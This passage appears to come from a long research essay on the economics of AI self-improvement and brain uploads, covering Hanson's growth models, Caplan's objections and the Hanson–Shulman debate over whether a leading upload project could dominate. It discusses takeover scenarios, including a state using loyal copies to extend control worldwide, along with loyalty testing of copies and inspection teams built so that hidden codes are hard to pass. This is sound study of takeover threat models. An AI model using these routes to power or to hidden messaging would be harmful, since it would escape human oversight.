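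There is also evidence against rapid improvement, much of it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The review cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. A company that could easily replace experiments with thought would presumably have used less computing on them. The review also cites a study which found that methods of training language models improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This supports Eth and Davidson's own worry that each increase in computing power may have made new easy improvements possible, which researchers with fixed hardware would not get.

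Two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. Their results were inconclusive. A direct test would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare what they achieved, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

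AI development faces another delay because training a new frontier model can take months. Forethought thinks this would delay runaway improvement more than prevent it, since developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also find that AI research probably hasn't yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Humans still do much of the research, so the calculation has to include how much each better model helps them. It multiplies three factors, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is more than 1.

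- The return to research, which is the same idea as r, comes out at about 1. Both the efficiency of AI training methods and the effort put into research roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
- The effect of capability on research is the uncertain factor. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

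Their rough estimate of the last factor is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which makes the whole product about 0.6. To pass the threshold, staff would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

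The true figure may well be lower than 9 percent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineers don't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points on the index are probably worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

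The result also depends on the estimate of the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. Using that figure, and changing nothing else, would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. So the finding is weak. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a note it published (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

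Some evidence also fits the pattern Hanson predicted. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Several prominent researchers have observed that these agents contribute to frontier research but have so far made only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

### What carries over to uploads

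The basic equation, the threshold at r = 1 and the possibility of a burst below it apply to any digital researchers, whether scanned or trained. The shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues found does not apply to uploads, because it arises from present AI systems only assisting human researchers. If uploads did all the research themselves, doubling efficiency would double the research workforce, and only the return to research would matter. The economists estimated that return at about 1, which is the threshold, but their estimate was for AI.

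The return may well be lower for uploads. Forethought doubled its estimate of r partly because AI software gains new abilities as well as efficiency, whereas more efficient emulation might only yield more copies of the same engineers. Without the doubling, Forethought's best guess of 1 to 4 would fall to about 0.5 to 2, before accounting for fixed hardware.

Uploads may also have less room for improvement than AI software. Davidson and Houlden guess that AI software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after it automates its own development. An emulation must keep behaving like a particular kind of brain, so the roughly 10,000-fold efficiency gain from simpler neurons may be the last that engineers can make without understanding whole circuits. If AI arrives first, AI researchers may have made the easy gains before anyone runs an upload. Uploads would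 then start out more efficient but have less left to gain.

Computer memory could stop the growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which researchers improve one necessary part of a system until another part accounts for nearly all the cost. Emulation looks prone to this because the 200,000-chip cluster described earlier has enough memory for only two coarse uploads, and software that did a hundredth of the arithmetic would not make room for a third. To fit more, engineers would have to compress the connections without damaging the person's memories and skills.

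A shortage of experiments should be less of a problem for upload engineers than for AI researchers, because many of the engineers' experiments would consist of running an altered upload to see whether it still worked. Each time efficiency doubled, the same test machines could run twice as many altered uploads. Reserving a third of the hardware for tests would shrink the workforce by a third, but it wouldn't change k. The exception is a comparison with the original, highly detailed emulation, which would still take as much computation as ever. Engineers could instead compare each version with the previous one, but small errors might add up over many versions.

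Uploads also avoid the months of retraining, because engineers could keep a person's connections and change only the program that runs them. But Forethought estimates that the computers needed to train a frontier AI model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Uploads don't need training runs, so their makers may not already have such a cluster.

Uploads would need time for safety tests rather than retraining. If nobody would move to a new version until a copy had lived on it for twenty subjective years, testing each version would take about a week at 1,000 times human speed. At ordinary speed it would take twenty years, however many uploads were working on the next version.

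## How fast could the uploaded population and its economy grow?

Better software lets the same computers run more uploads, but Hanson's forecast of extremely fast growth depends mostly on owners buying more computers. He expects uploads to help produce more hardware, which would then run more uploads, until the world economy doubled every few weeks instead of every fifteen years or so.

### Wages fall towards the cost of hardware

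In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The copy will start without savings or a job, and may have to borrow money to buy the computer she runs on. The lawyer might agree if her copy could repay the loan from her wages and still have a life worth living. Each new copy lowers the wage for contract law a little, and copying continues until the wage is close to the lowest that any competent uploaded lawyer will accept. Even if most lawyers refuse to work for so little, copies of a single lawyer who agrees can fill every post.

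Lenders would speed this up by looking for able people who are content with very little, since they are the most likely to repay. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) predicts that nearly all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of an upload's hardware and utilities once uploads of a thousand different people compete for jobs. These uploads would work most of the time, but they need not go hungry or live in squalor, because their homes would be virtual.

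Wages can't fall faster than the cost of hardware, however cheap copying is. Suppose an upload initially costs $200,000 a year to run and computing costs halve every two years. Uploads would at first displace only workers who cost more than that, and the running cost would take about 15 years to fall to $1,000. Uploads bidding for the same chips could also keep hardware rents high for a while. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions other delays, including that people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues. Uploads without good bodies also can't clean a building, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

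Machines have replaced workers for centuries without driving down wages overall. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson explains that a machine usually takes over some tasks and makes the remaining ones more valuable. Mass-produced cars put stable hands out of work but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Uploads would be different because they could do almost any task that people can, leaving few for people to move into. Some rich customers might insist on human waiters or singers, whose wages could then rise. Most other biological humans could no longer live on their wages.

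### Living on capital

Biological humans would need income from property instead, such as land, company shares or loans to uploads. Hanson expects this property to gain value about as fast as the economy grows. If the economy doubled every month and $1,000 of shares kept pace, they would be worth about $8 million after 13 months. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes the remaining humans as "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy", extremely rich and no longer useful.

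This would do nothing for people who own no shares. Hanson estimates that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so most people there depend mainly on income that uploads would take away. In 1994 he advised readers to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages in advance. He also suggested that governments tax uploads and compensate the losers. He admitted that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich, because each upload would own so little. All of this assumes that uploads would continue to respect humans' property.

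### Why copyable workers speed up growth

A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to staff it, and no country can double its workforce in a year. Adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If the workers are uploads, factories can produce them along with the machines, and Hanson considers this the main reason growth would speed up. He thinks running uploads faster would add little, because a faster upload needs proportionally more hardware.

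Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the late 1990s, puts this into a standard growth model:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. For example, doubling K alone raises output by 41 percent. Before uploads, L grows by 1.5 percent a year along with the human population. Once uploads arrive, L also includes machine workers, which investors add for as long as doing so is profitable. Technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years.

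With these numbers, output doubles every 16 years without uploads and every 18 months with them. If humans keep a fifth of labour's role, because customers want some services from them, the doubling time is 27 months. If the exponents are a fifth larger, the doubling time drops below 6 months.

The model lets investors add factories, computers and workers instantly, which is not a conservative assumption, although Hanson calls the basic assumptions conservative. The result also depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years instead of every two, the same formula would give a doubling time of almost three years. If they stopped falling, output would grow by 4.3 percent a year, the same rate the model gives without uploads when prices are falling. The exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent, and growth has to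 rely on continual improvements in technology.

In another version of the model, technology improves with experience, so faster production brings faster progress. Giving machines less than 4 percent of labour's role then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 4 percent, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. Because a small change in one assumption can make this much difference, the model is a poor guide to the actual rate, but it shows that copyable workers could make growth much faster under ordinary economic assumptions. Hanson bases his claim that the economy would double every month or faster on the history of growth and on how quickly machines can make more machines.

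### The pattern of past growth eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He models history as a few eras, each with a constant doubling time for output. A new way of producing things starts out tiny and grows faster than the old one until it dominates the economy. In the 2000 revision, his preferred model has three human eras.

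| Era | Doubling time | Growth compared with the era before | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times as fast | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times as fast | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times as fast | More than 9.2 |

If growth sped up again by one of these factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The industrial era has already lasted for more doublings than either era before it, so a new era might seem overdue.

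This is very little evidence, because humans have gone through only two such transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. To get a third, Hanson compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years, which he concedes is not obviously economic growth. The figures for early eras are also rough, because they come from estimates of ancient populations.

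The predicted doubling time also depends on the type of curve. Hanson's simpler model adds four exponential curves together and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, and the next doubling time could then be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range of "between one month and four years". In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

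Another problem with his preferred model is that the economy hasn't reached the 6.3-year doubling time in the table. Hanson explained that the world was still in a slow transition to that rate, which implies that growth should have been speeding up. But world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson says that a 60- to 250-fold speedup would shorten today's 15-year doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, and his range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

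Hanson tested his method by fitting the models to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The simpler model predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred one predicted only 22-fold. But the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so this doesn't test whether the method can predict a new era. A harder test would be to forecast from 1700, using only the two earlier speedups. Farming output doubled about every 900 years, so the method would have predicted a next doubling time of four to six years. The actual figure was about 15 years, so the forecast would have been too short by a factor of about three, but far closer than assuming that doubling would still take 900 years.

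Roodman treats the same history as one long acceleration, not a series of separate eras. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, because more people with more resources have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. His central estimate implies that each doubling of output makes growth about 46 percent faster. Starting from the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, and ignoring random shocks, the doubling time would fall below a year after about eight more doublings, with no sudden jump to monthly doubling. If nothing intervened, the model's output would become infinite, with a median date of 2047.

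Roodman knows that this is physically impossible and takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population didn't follow the curve, partly because richer people chose to have fewer children. Uploads could restore the old connection between output and population, since anyone with money could add workers. That makes a new acceleration more plausible, but we can't tell from past growth rates how large it would be. Hanson's wording has become more cautious. In a later post, he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy "may double every few months or faster" (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*).

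### How long machines take to reproduce themselves

Hanson's other argument is based on manufacturing. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines similar in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. Engineers have also sketched systems that could copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months. He concludes from these figures that present technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he expects further innovation to shorten that time.

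The lower end of his range makes sense if each new machine goes to work as soon as it is finished. A shop that could make the equivalent of all its own machines in a month would then double in about three weeks, because the new machines help to make the rest. A system that needs a year would double in a little over eight months.

But a machine shop buys steel, motors, electricity and control chips from other companies. If those suppliers grow more slowly than the shop, it soon runs out of parts. The suppliers in turn need mines, power stations and buildings, which take longer to reproduce than a lathe. The more complete designs are closer to what an upload economy would need, but they are also slower. In rich countries, all the buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth roughly three years of output, so even an economy that consumed nothing would take about three years to duplicate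 them at today's rate of production. Uploads could grow faster than that, because they would need few houses or roads and could keep factories running all night.

Delays between starting a machine and using it also slow growth. Suppose each unit of capital starts a new units every month, and each takes T months to come into use. The monthly growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(g×T) = a

If machines reproduce at Hanson's rate of once every one to three months and there is no production delay, the economy doubles every three weeks to two months. An advanced computer chip spends around three months in the plant, and that delay lengthens the doubling time to two to four months. If a new chip plant must also be built first, which takes two years, the economy doubles every seven to ten months.

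Chip plants now often take more than two years to build. Hanson expects uploads to build with prefabricated modules, which would shorten the delay, and builders in an economy growing this fast would pay a great deal to save a week. But for the economy to double every month when plants take three months to build, each plant would have to start building capacity equal to its own every five or six days.

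### From one million uploads to eight billion

One million uploads would need 13 doublings to reach eight billion, about the number of people alive today. At one doubling a month, that would take 13 months. The table compares this with slower rates.

| Assumption | Doubling time | One million to eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's monthly doubling | 1 month | 13 months |
| Machine-shop rate with a three-month delay | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 years |
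| Machine-shop rate with a two-year delay | 7 to 10 months | 8 to 11 years |
| Growth of leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | Nearly 10 years |
| Workforce in Hanson's formal model | 10 months | 11 years |
| Growth of the present world economy | 15 years | 195 years |

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. The world's stock of AI chips is growing almost as fast. In Hanson's formal model, the uploaded workforce grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is faster than the economy because each worker gets cheaper.

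Even if AI hardware only kept growing at its recent pace, uploads could outnumber biological humans in about a decade. This would be a slow takeoff by the usual definition, though still very fast by historical standards. AI hardware has grown so quickly partly because companies diverted money, electricity and factory space from other uses. They can't do that indefinitely, so to sustain that growth, uploads would have to make the rest of the economy grow too.

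The starting number also matters. The AI chips of 2026 could hold about 400 coarse uploads. At 2.5-fold growth a year, going from 400 to one million would take another eight and a half years, unless engineers made the software more efficient or computers had improved a great deal before the first upload ran.

The number of uploads can also be a misleading measure of how much thinking they do if they run at different speeds. A million uploads at 1,000 times human speed would do as much thinking as a billion people, so their number would need to double only three times to match eight billion people.

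### Power, robots and raw materials

A shortage of electricity would stop this growth early if uploads ran on today's chips. A spiking-neuron upload running at human speed needs about a thousand H100 chips for its arithmetic. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts, so one upload would use about 700 kilowatts. A million uploads would use a fifth of the world's present electricity supply, and eight billion would use about 1,600 times the whole supply. The real demand would be higher, because these figures leave out cooling and the extra chips needed for memory.

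A brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows hardware far more efficient than today's. Eight billion uploads as efficient as brains would use less than 5 percent of today's electricity. In The Age of Em, Hanson supposes that engineers will develop reversible computers, which waste much less energy than present ones. Even so, he expects uploads to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, and describes cities where cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume.

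Monthly doubling would run into larger limits soon afterwards. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 trillion watts. If energy use doubled every month, it would match the sunlight in about 13 months. Output could grow for longer if it needed less and less energy, or if fusion or power stations in space added to the supply. In his paper on growth eras, Hanson expects even a much slower new era to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

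A shortage of robots could limit growth before a shortage of electricity does. Uploaded engineers could design a mine, but until there are enough robots, they would need biological humans to dig it and to work in power stations and chip plants. Those workers' wages might rise while office wages collapsed. Uploads could operate robots more skilfully than today's software does, but they would first have to build hundreds of millions of them, which takes metal, motors and factories.

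Raw materials are harder to judge. The Earth's crust contains plenty of silicon and iron, and high prices would encourage recycling and mining of poorer ores. But opening a mine now takes years, and an economy that doubled monthly would need twice as much material each month unless products became smaller or lighter. These problems don't rule out an economy far larger than today's, but they make it unlikely that every necessary input could double each month from the start.

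### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, praised Hanson as a thinker but attacked *The Age of Em* in 2016. His general complaint, in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, is that even if uploads are possible, "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous". In a ten-point summary on Econlib, he predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, much less in a month, because of too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He added that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Hanson doesn't have it.

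Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck Caplan meant, and why no technology could ever double the infrastructure in a year. He thought Caplan was in effect claiming that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. Another reader argued that an upload needs only hardware, electricity, a site and a network connection, and saw no reason those couldn't double every month.

An upload needs few things, but each depends on a long chain of suppliers. Caplan is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is thin, since Hanson has only two past transitions and an estimate for machine shops. Caplan's "never" is harder to defend, because Hanson's formal model gets close to annual doubling with ordinary assumptions, and some people who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion still expect growth of that order. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), for example, the AI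 forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say they expect advanced AI to make the economy double every year or two.

In his reply, *My Questions For Bryan*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks critics to set aside how likely or desirable the scenario is and judge whether the book's forecasts follow from standard academic theory. The wage forecast does well by this test, because if employers can copy workers freely, competition should push wages towards the cost of making another copy. The forecast of monthly doubling does worse, because the one-month figure doesn't come from standard theory.

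He gives a better answer on bottlenecks in an Overcoming Bias post about innovation, where he argues that an industry only moderately limited by slow physical processes can spend more to get around them, so its progress slows only modestly. The same could be true of construction, where a company can pay for more cranes and night shifts. But it can't shorten every step this way, and growth depends on the steps that remain.

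Political bottlenecks may be the most serious, at least early on. Governments could refuse permission for power stations or limit copying, and courts would still work at human speed. Hanson thinks the profits would create a huge black market unless governments enforced such limits worldwide. But a chip plant or a data centre that uses as much power as a city would be hard to hide, so limits in the few countries that make advanced chips might slow growth considerably.

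### What experts expect for digital minds in general

Nobody has surveyed economists about how fast an uploaded population would grow. The closest evidence is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey about digital minds, meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience. It questioned 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

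Participants estimated how many years it would take after the first digital mind for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity is how much a being can benefit or suffer in ways that matter morally.

| Humans matched in welfare capacity | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1 year | 12.9 years |
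| One million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| One billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| One trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Several said they were very unsure of their answers, especially for a trillion.

These estimates cover every kind of digital mind and aren't headcounts. One mind capable of much deeper suffering than a human could count as many, and a million useful but unconscious AI workers would count as none. Participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI produced by machine learning by 2040. That assumption makes fast growth more likely, because AI companies would probably already have the computers to run many copies. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

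The participants' reasons are more useful for thinking about uploads than their numbers. Those who expected fast growth pointed to spare computing power, cheap copying and rich companies, while others expected shortages of energy, capital or robots, or a ban. One calculation was based on the assumption that a digital mind needs only 10^15 operations a second, a thousandth of the figure for a spiking-neuron upload. Participants also raised the possibility that brain simulations would multiply more slowly than machine-learning systems.

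## Could the first group of uploads get too far ahead to be caught?

An uploaded population that doubles every few months could belong to thousands of rival companies or to one, and we can't tell which from its total growth rate. In a November 2008 exchange from the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson and Shulman disagreed about whether the first group of uploads could stay ahead even of other uploads. Hanson described how a race to build uploads might go if no other human-level AI existed, and Shulman replied in comments and in two posts of his own.

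### Shulman's case for a runaway leader

The first project to build an upload might employ thousands of human engineers whose ability varies widely. Shulman argues that once running an uploaded engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project can fill its laboratory with copies of its best engineer while its rivals are still recruiting.

The leader gets far more research from each dollar than anyone else, which gives it a strong reason not to sell its uploads yet. Customers might copy the design, and the price of uploaded labour would then collapse. The design would be worth much more if the project kept it secret for a few months while its uploads improved it. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies already keep their source code private and sell only services. Shulman thought a private project could likewise pay for its computers by selling finished work, without revealing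 who had produced it.

In his most extreme scenario, the leader is a country that controls a large share of the world's computers. It scans only people it trusts and gives the copies most of its computing power. The copies do billions of years of skilled work, build new infrastructure within days, and extend the country's control to the rest of the world. New factories could hardly appear that fast, but the copies wouldn't need them for the first part of the plan, improving their own software.

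### Hanson's case for a close race

Hanson found it hard to see how the first group to make uploads could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He thought the exclusive right to make an upload that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, but he doubted that anyone would risk a trillion on a project with a 1 percent chance of success. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with those odds cost less than a billion. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. News of even a very expensive success would then bring in enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to be able to adopt the winner's method.

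In that year, the leader would also have to make its uploads cheap enough to sell, and another group might manage that first. Regulators might take months or years to approve uploads for sale, and customers would need time to reorganise their businesses. Meanwhile, the leader's know-how could leak to rivals.

Leaks are central to Hanson's argument. He thinks humans gained a huge lead over chimpanzees mainly because chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads over other people, who could learn from them. He expected uploads to follow the same pattern. The leading company might make trillions in profit, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the industrial revolution, but neither could simply take over.

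Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for months and that armed forces have kept some for much longer. He said that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its secrets fairly well from Nazi Germany but not from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. Copies of one loyal person might be excellent at keeping secrets. But until the copies start work, a project has to rely on human staff, any of whom could give the design away.

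Hanson also accused Shulman of confusing wealth with an advantage in research. Suppose an uploaded engineer costs the project $20,000 a year to run but could earn $200,000 working for somebody else. If she stays in the project's laboratory, the project gives up $200,000 of income, so her research isn't cheap. Hanson's objection is a good one once uploads are for sale. Before then, rivals can't hire her, and the leading project in Shulman's scenario keeps its research advantage for as long as it keeps the design to itself.

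### Could a rival borrow enough to catch up?

The economist James Miller raised another objection to Shulman's argument. Suppose firm A can make cheap uploads and firm B can't yet, so a dollar earns more for A than for B. If investors expect B to make a profit eventually, they will lend it as much as it needs, so A's higher earnings don't give it a financial advantage.

Shulman answered that investors lend only if they expect courts to enforce the debt and governments not to seize the company. A borrower that succeeded in the way he imagined might be too powerful for its creditors to sue.

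Miller's point also doesn't remove A's head start. A loan lets B hire more human engineers and rent more computers, but B still can't copy A's engineers. Investors will finance B only if they think second place will be valuable. In Hanson's competitive economy it would be, since he thought companies that copied the pioneers might earn more than the pioneers did. If A could dominate the market before B had a product, investors would have little reason to lend to B. So the argument from capital markets works best if the leader's advantage is already fairly small.

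### State takeover and the fear of war

Shulman doubted that the leading developer would remain a private company. Uploads could put most people out of work and upset the military balance, and he thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the project. He thought governments were less likely to knowingly leave uploads in private hands than to let citizens own nuclear missiles.

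A state could also avoid several of the delays Hanson described. It could supply the project with computers without waiting for sales, approve its own uploads, and use national security laws to keep the staff quiet. But officials would have to recognise the danger before the company had sold its uploads or lost control of the design.

Miller thought governments would have years of warning, because even a very expensive first upload would show everyone that cheap ones were coming. He predicted that governments would spend trillions on the race. The American and Chinese armed forces might then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone went slowly and carefully. Miller hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and the Americans could take care, but he thought China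 was growing too fast for this to be likely.

Such a race could be very dangerous even if nobody got too far ahead to be caught. Two states with similar budgets and several years of warning might well finish close together.

Hanson worried most that this kind of thinking could cause a war. If each side believes that the other wants total victory, it will refuse to cooperate, suppress dissent at home and put all its resources into winning. He saw uploads as one more technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs, "nothing like nukes", which are useful only for war. He also argued that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races, partly because they overestimate the benefits of being first.

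Shulman said he did not think peace was impossible. He argued that if states could see a winner-take-all technology coming, they would need either treaties with inspections or a leader whose motives they could trust, and he preferred treaties.

Yudkowsky tried to identify when Hanson's warning applies. If technology advances smoothly, no project can dominate the others, even if they all keep secrets. If progress is steeper, a project that keeps secrets can pull ahead, but sharing would keep the projects close together. In the most extreme case, a single discovery gives one project the option of taking over the world, even if everyone had shared their results until the day before. Only in the second case can a belief in total war bring about the outcome people fear. Yudkowsky put AI in the third. Uploads seem to fit the second better, because early gains would probably come from improvements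 that projects could share.

Hanson accepted one dangerous possibility, that a single group might make the final breakthrough in modelling when computing already cost far less than human labour. That group could suddenly become enormously rich, and if it thought it was in a total war, it might turn its wealth into military power. If scanning and modelling were instead ready well before computers were cheap, uploads would replace workers gradually as computing costs fell. Much of his disagreement with Shulman therefore depends on how much computing power is available when the first upload runs.

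### What six months would be worth

The table shows what a lead of six calendar months amounts to at three speeds. Its last two columns use Amdahl's law to estimate how many years of human-speed work a project would complete in that time.

| Speedup | Subjective time in six months | Progress if 10% of the work is waiting | Progress if half the work is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
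| 100 | 50 years | 4.6 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 500 years | 5 years | 1 year |

The subjective centuries are useful for work that is almost entirely thinking, such as mathematics, planning or learning a profession from books. They also help with software if the uploads have enough other computers to run tests. They help much less with chips or medicine. If cultured neurons need three months to mature, even an upload running 1,000 times as fast as a human could complete only two rounds of experiments on them in six months.

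A leak could wipe out most of the advantage. If a rival obtained the leader's improved upload at the end of the six months, it would also get the skills the upload had spent 500 years learning.

Even without a leak, a rival might catch up because research gets harder. Suppose two projects each start with a million uploaded researchers, but one starts six months after the other. In Shulman's growth equation, if each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much total research, the leader is about 26 times as efficient as its rival when the rival starts. Six months later the leader is only twice as efficient, and after another six months 1.5 times. If efficiency instead doubles every time total research doubles, the leader's advantage never shrinks, and with better returns than that it widens.

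Fast economic growth would make a short lead more important. In an economy that doubled every month, a project that grew at the same rate would expand its output 4,096-fold in a year. The same growth would take 180 years at today's rate. Hanson expects growth to be that fast, so his estimate of a one-year lead is less reassuring than it sounds. He could answer that much of the year would pass before uploads were cheap enough to cause such growth, and that the leader's suppliers and customers would grow along with it. The risk therefore depends on how far ahead the leader still is when uploads become affordable.

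### Why copies that accept deletion can stay united

A large lead would be useless if the leader's uploads fought each other. In his 2010 paper, Shulman explains how a superorganism could avoid such fighting.

Managers would first save an upload's state and test copies made from it. They could put the copies in staged situations, question them for as long as they liked and examine the software directly. If the copies proved loyal, the managers could make any number of workers from the same saved state. Each worker would do a short job and then agree to be deleted, and a fresh copy would replace it, so no copy would live long enough for its loyalties to change much. If a job required new knowledge, the managers could save another state after the upload had learned it and make the next workers from that.

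Most people would refuse to work under these conditions, but a project needs only a few suitable volunteers. Shulman thinks some people's views about personal identity would make deletion acceptable to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's psychology, such as memories and intentions. Someone who agreed might see deletion at the end of the day, with last night's copy living on, as no worse than forgetting a night out. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Other volunteers might believe deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

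Competition would favour such groups. Shulman thinks that starting every short job with a rested copy might multiply productivity several times over. The groups could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best students. Suppose an ordinary upload earns just enough to rent its hardware. A superorganism that could do the same work with half the hardware could pay twice the rent for each machine, and would soon price the ordinary upload out.

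A superorganism could also limit its own numbers. If an improved worker copied herself without restraint, she would drive down her own wages until little profit was left to pay for further improvements. Copies with the same aims could agree to stay scarce without needing patents or courts to enforce it.

Some governments might ban these practices. But if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be much richer and stronger than one that didn't. Shulman expects other countries to drop their bans or fall under its influence. He adds that superorganisms might be less afraid of war. If an attack would win the war but kill 90 percent of the attacker's people, self-interested individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members once it had rebuilt the computers. This argument is less convincing if other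 powers are watching, because a country that had just lost most of its people and machines might be easy for them to attack.

### Overriding human values or enforcing treaties

Shulman thinks superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted upload, and perhaps assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. If the uploads had bad values, it might be impossible to replace them.

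But competition without any such authority could also destroy what people value. A group might find a change that makes its uploads more productive but increases the risk of insanity or alters their values. Its rivals would have to adopt the change or be unable to pay for their hardware. After enough such changes, the population might be extremely productive but contain nothing that earlier humans or uploads would have considered worthwhile.

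Superorganisms might prevent this because they could enforce agreements between groups that don't trust each other. Shulman imagines two states that want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of its own upload to a joint inspection team, which runs inside a program whose code both sides can examine. All the inspectors see the same sensor data, and any of them can raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, so it is hard to hide codes in them. After the inspection, the team returns to an earlier saved state and forgets everything else it saw.

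States often resist inspections because the inspectors may also be spies. This method could let inspectors search the most sensitive laboratories without taking secrets home. The states would still have to trust the computer that runs the inspectors, because a side that could tamper with it could show the inspectors false data or copy their memories before the reset.

Shulman concludes that it might be best to select and test the earliest uploads for good character, because they could have more influence over later values than anyone else.

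### Hanson's doubts about loyal copies

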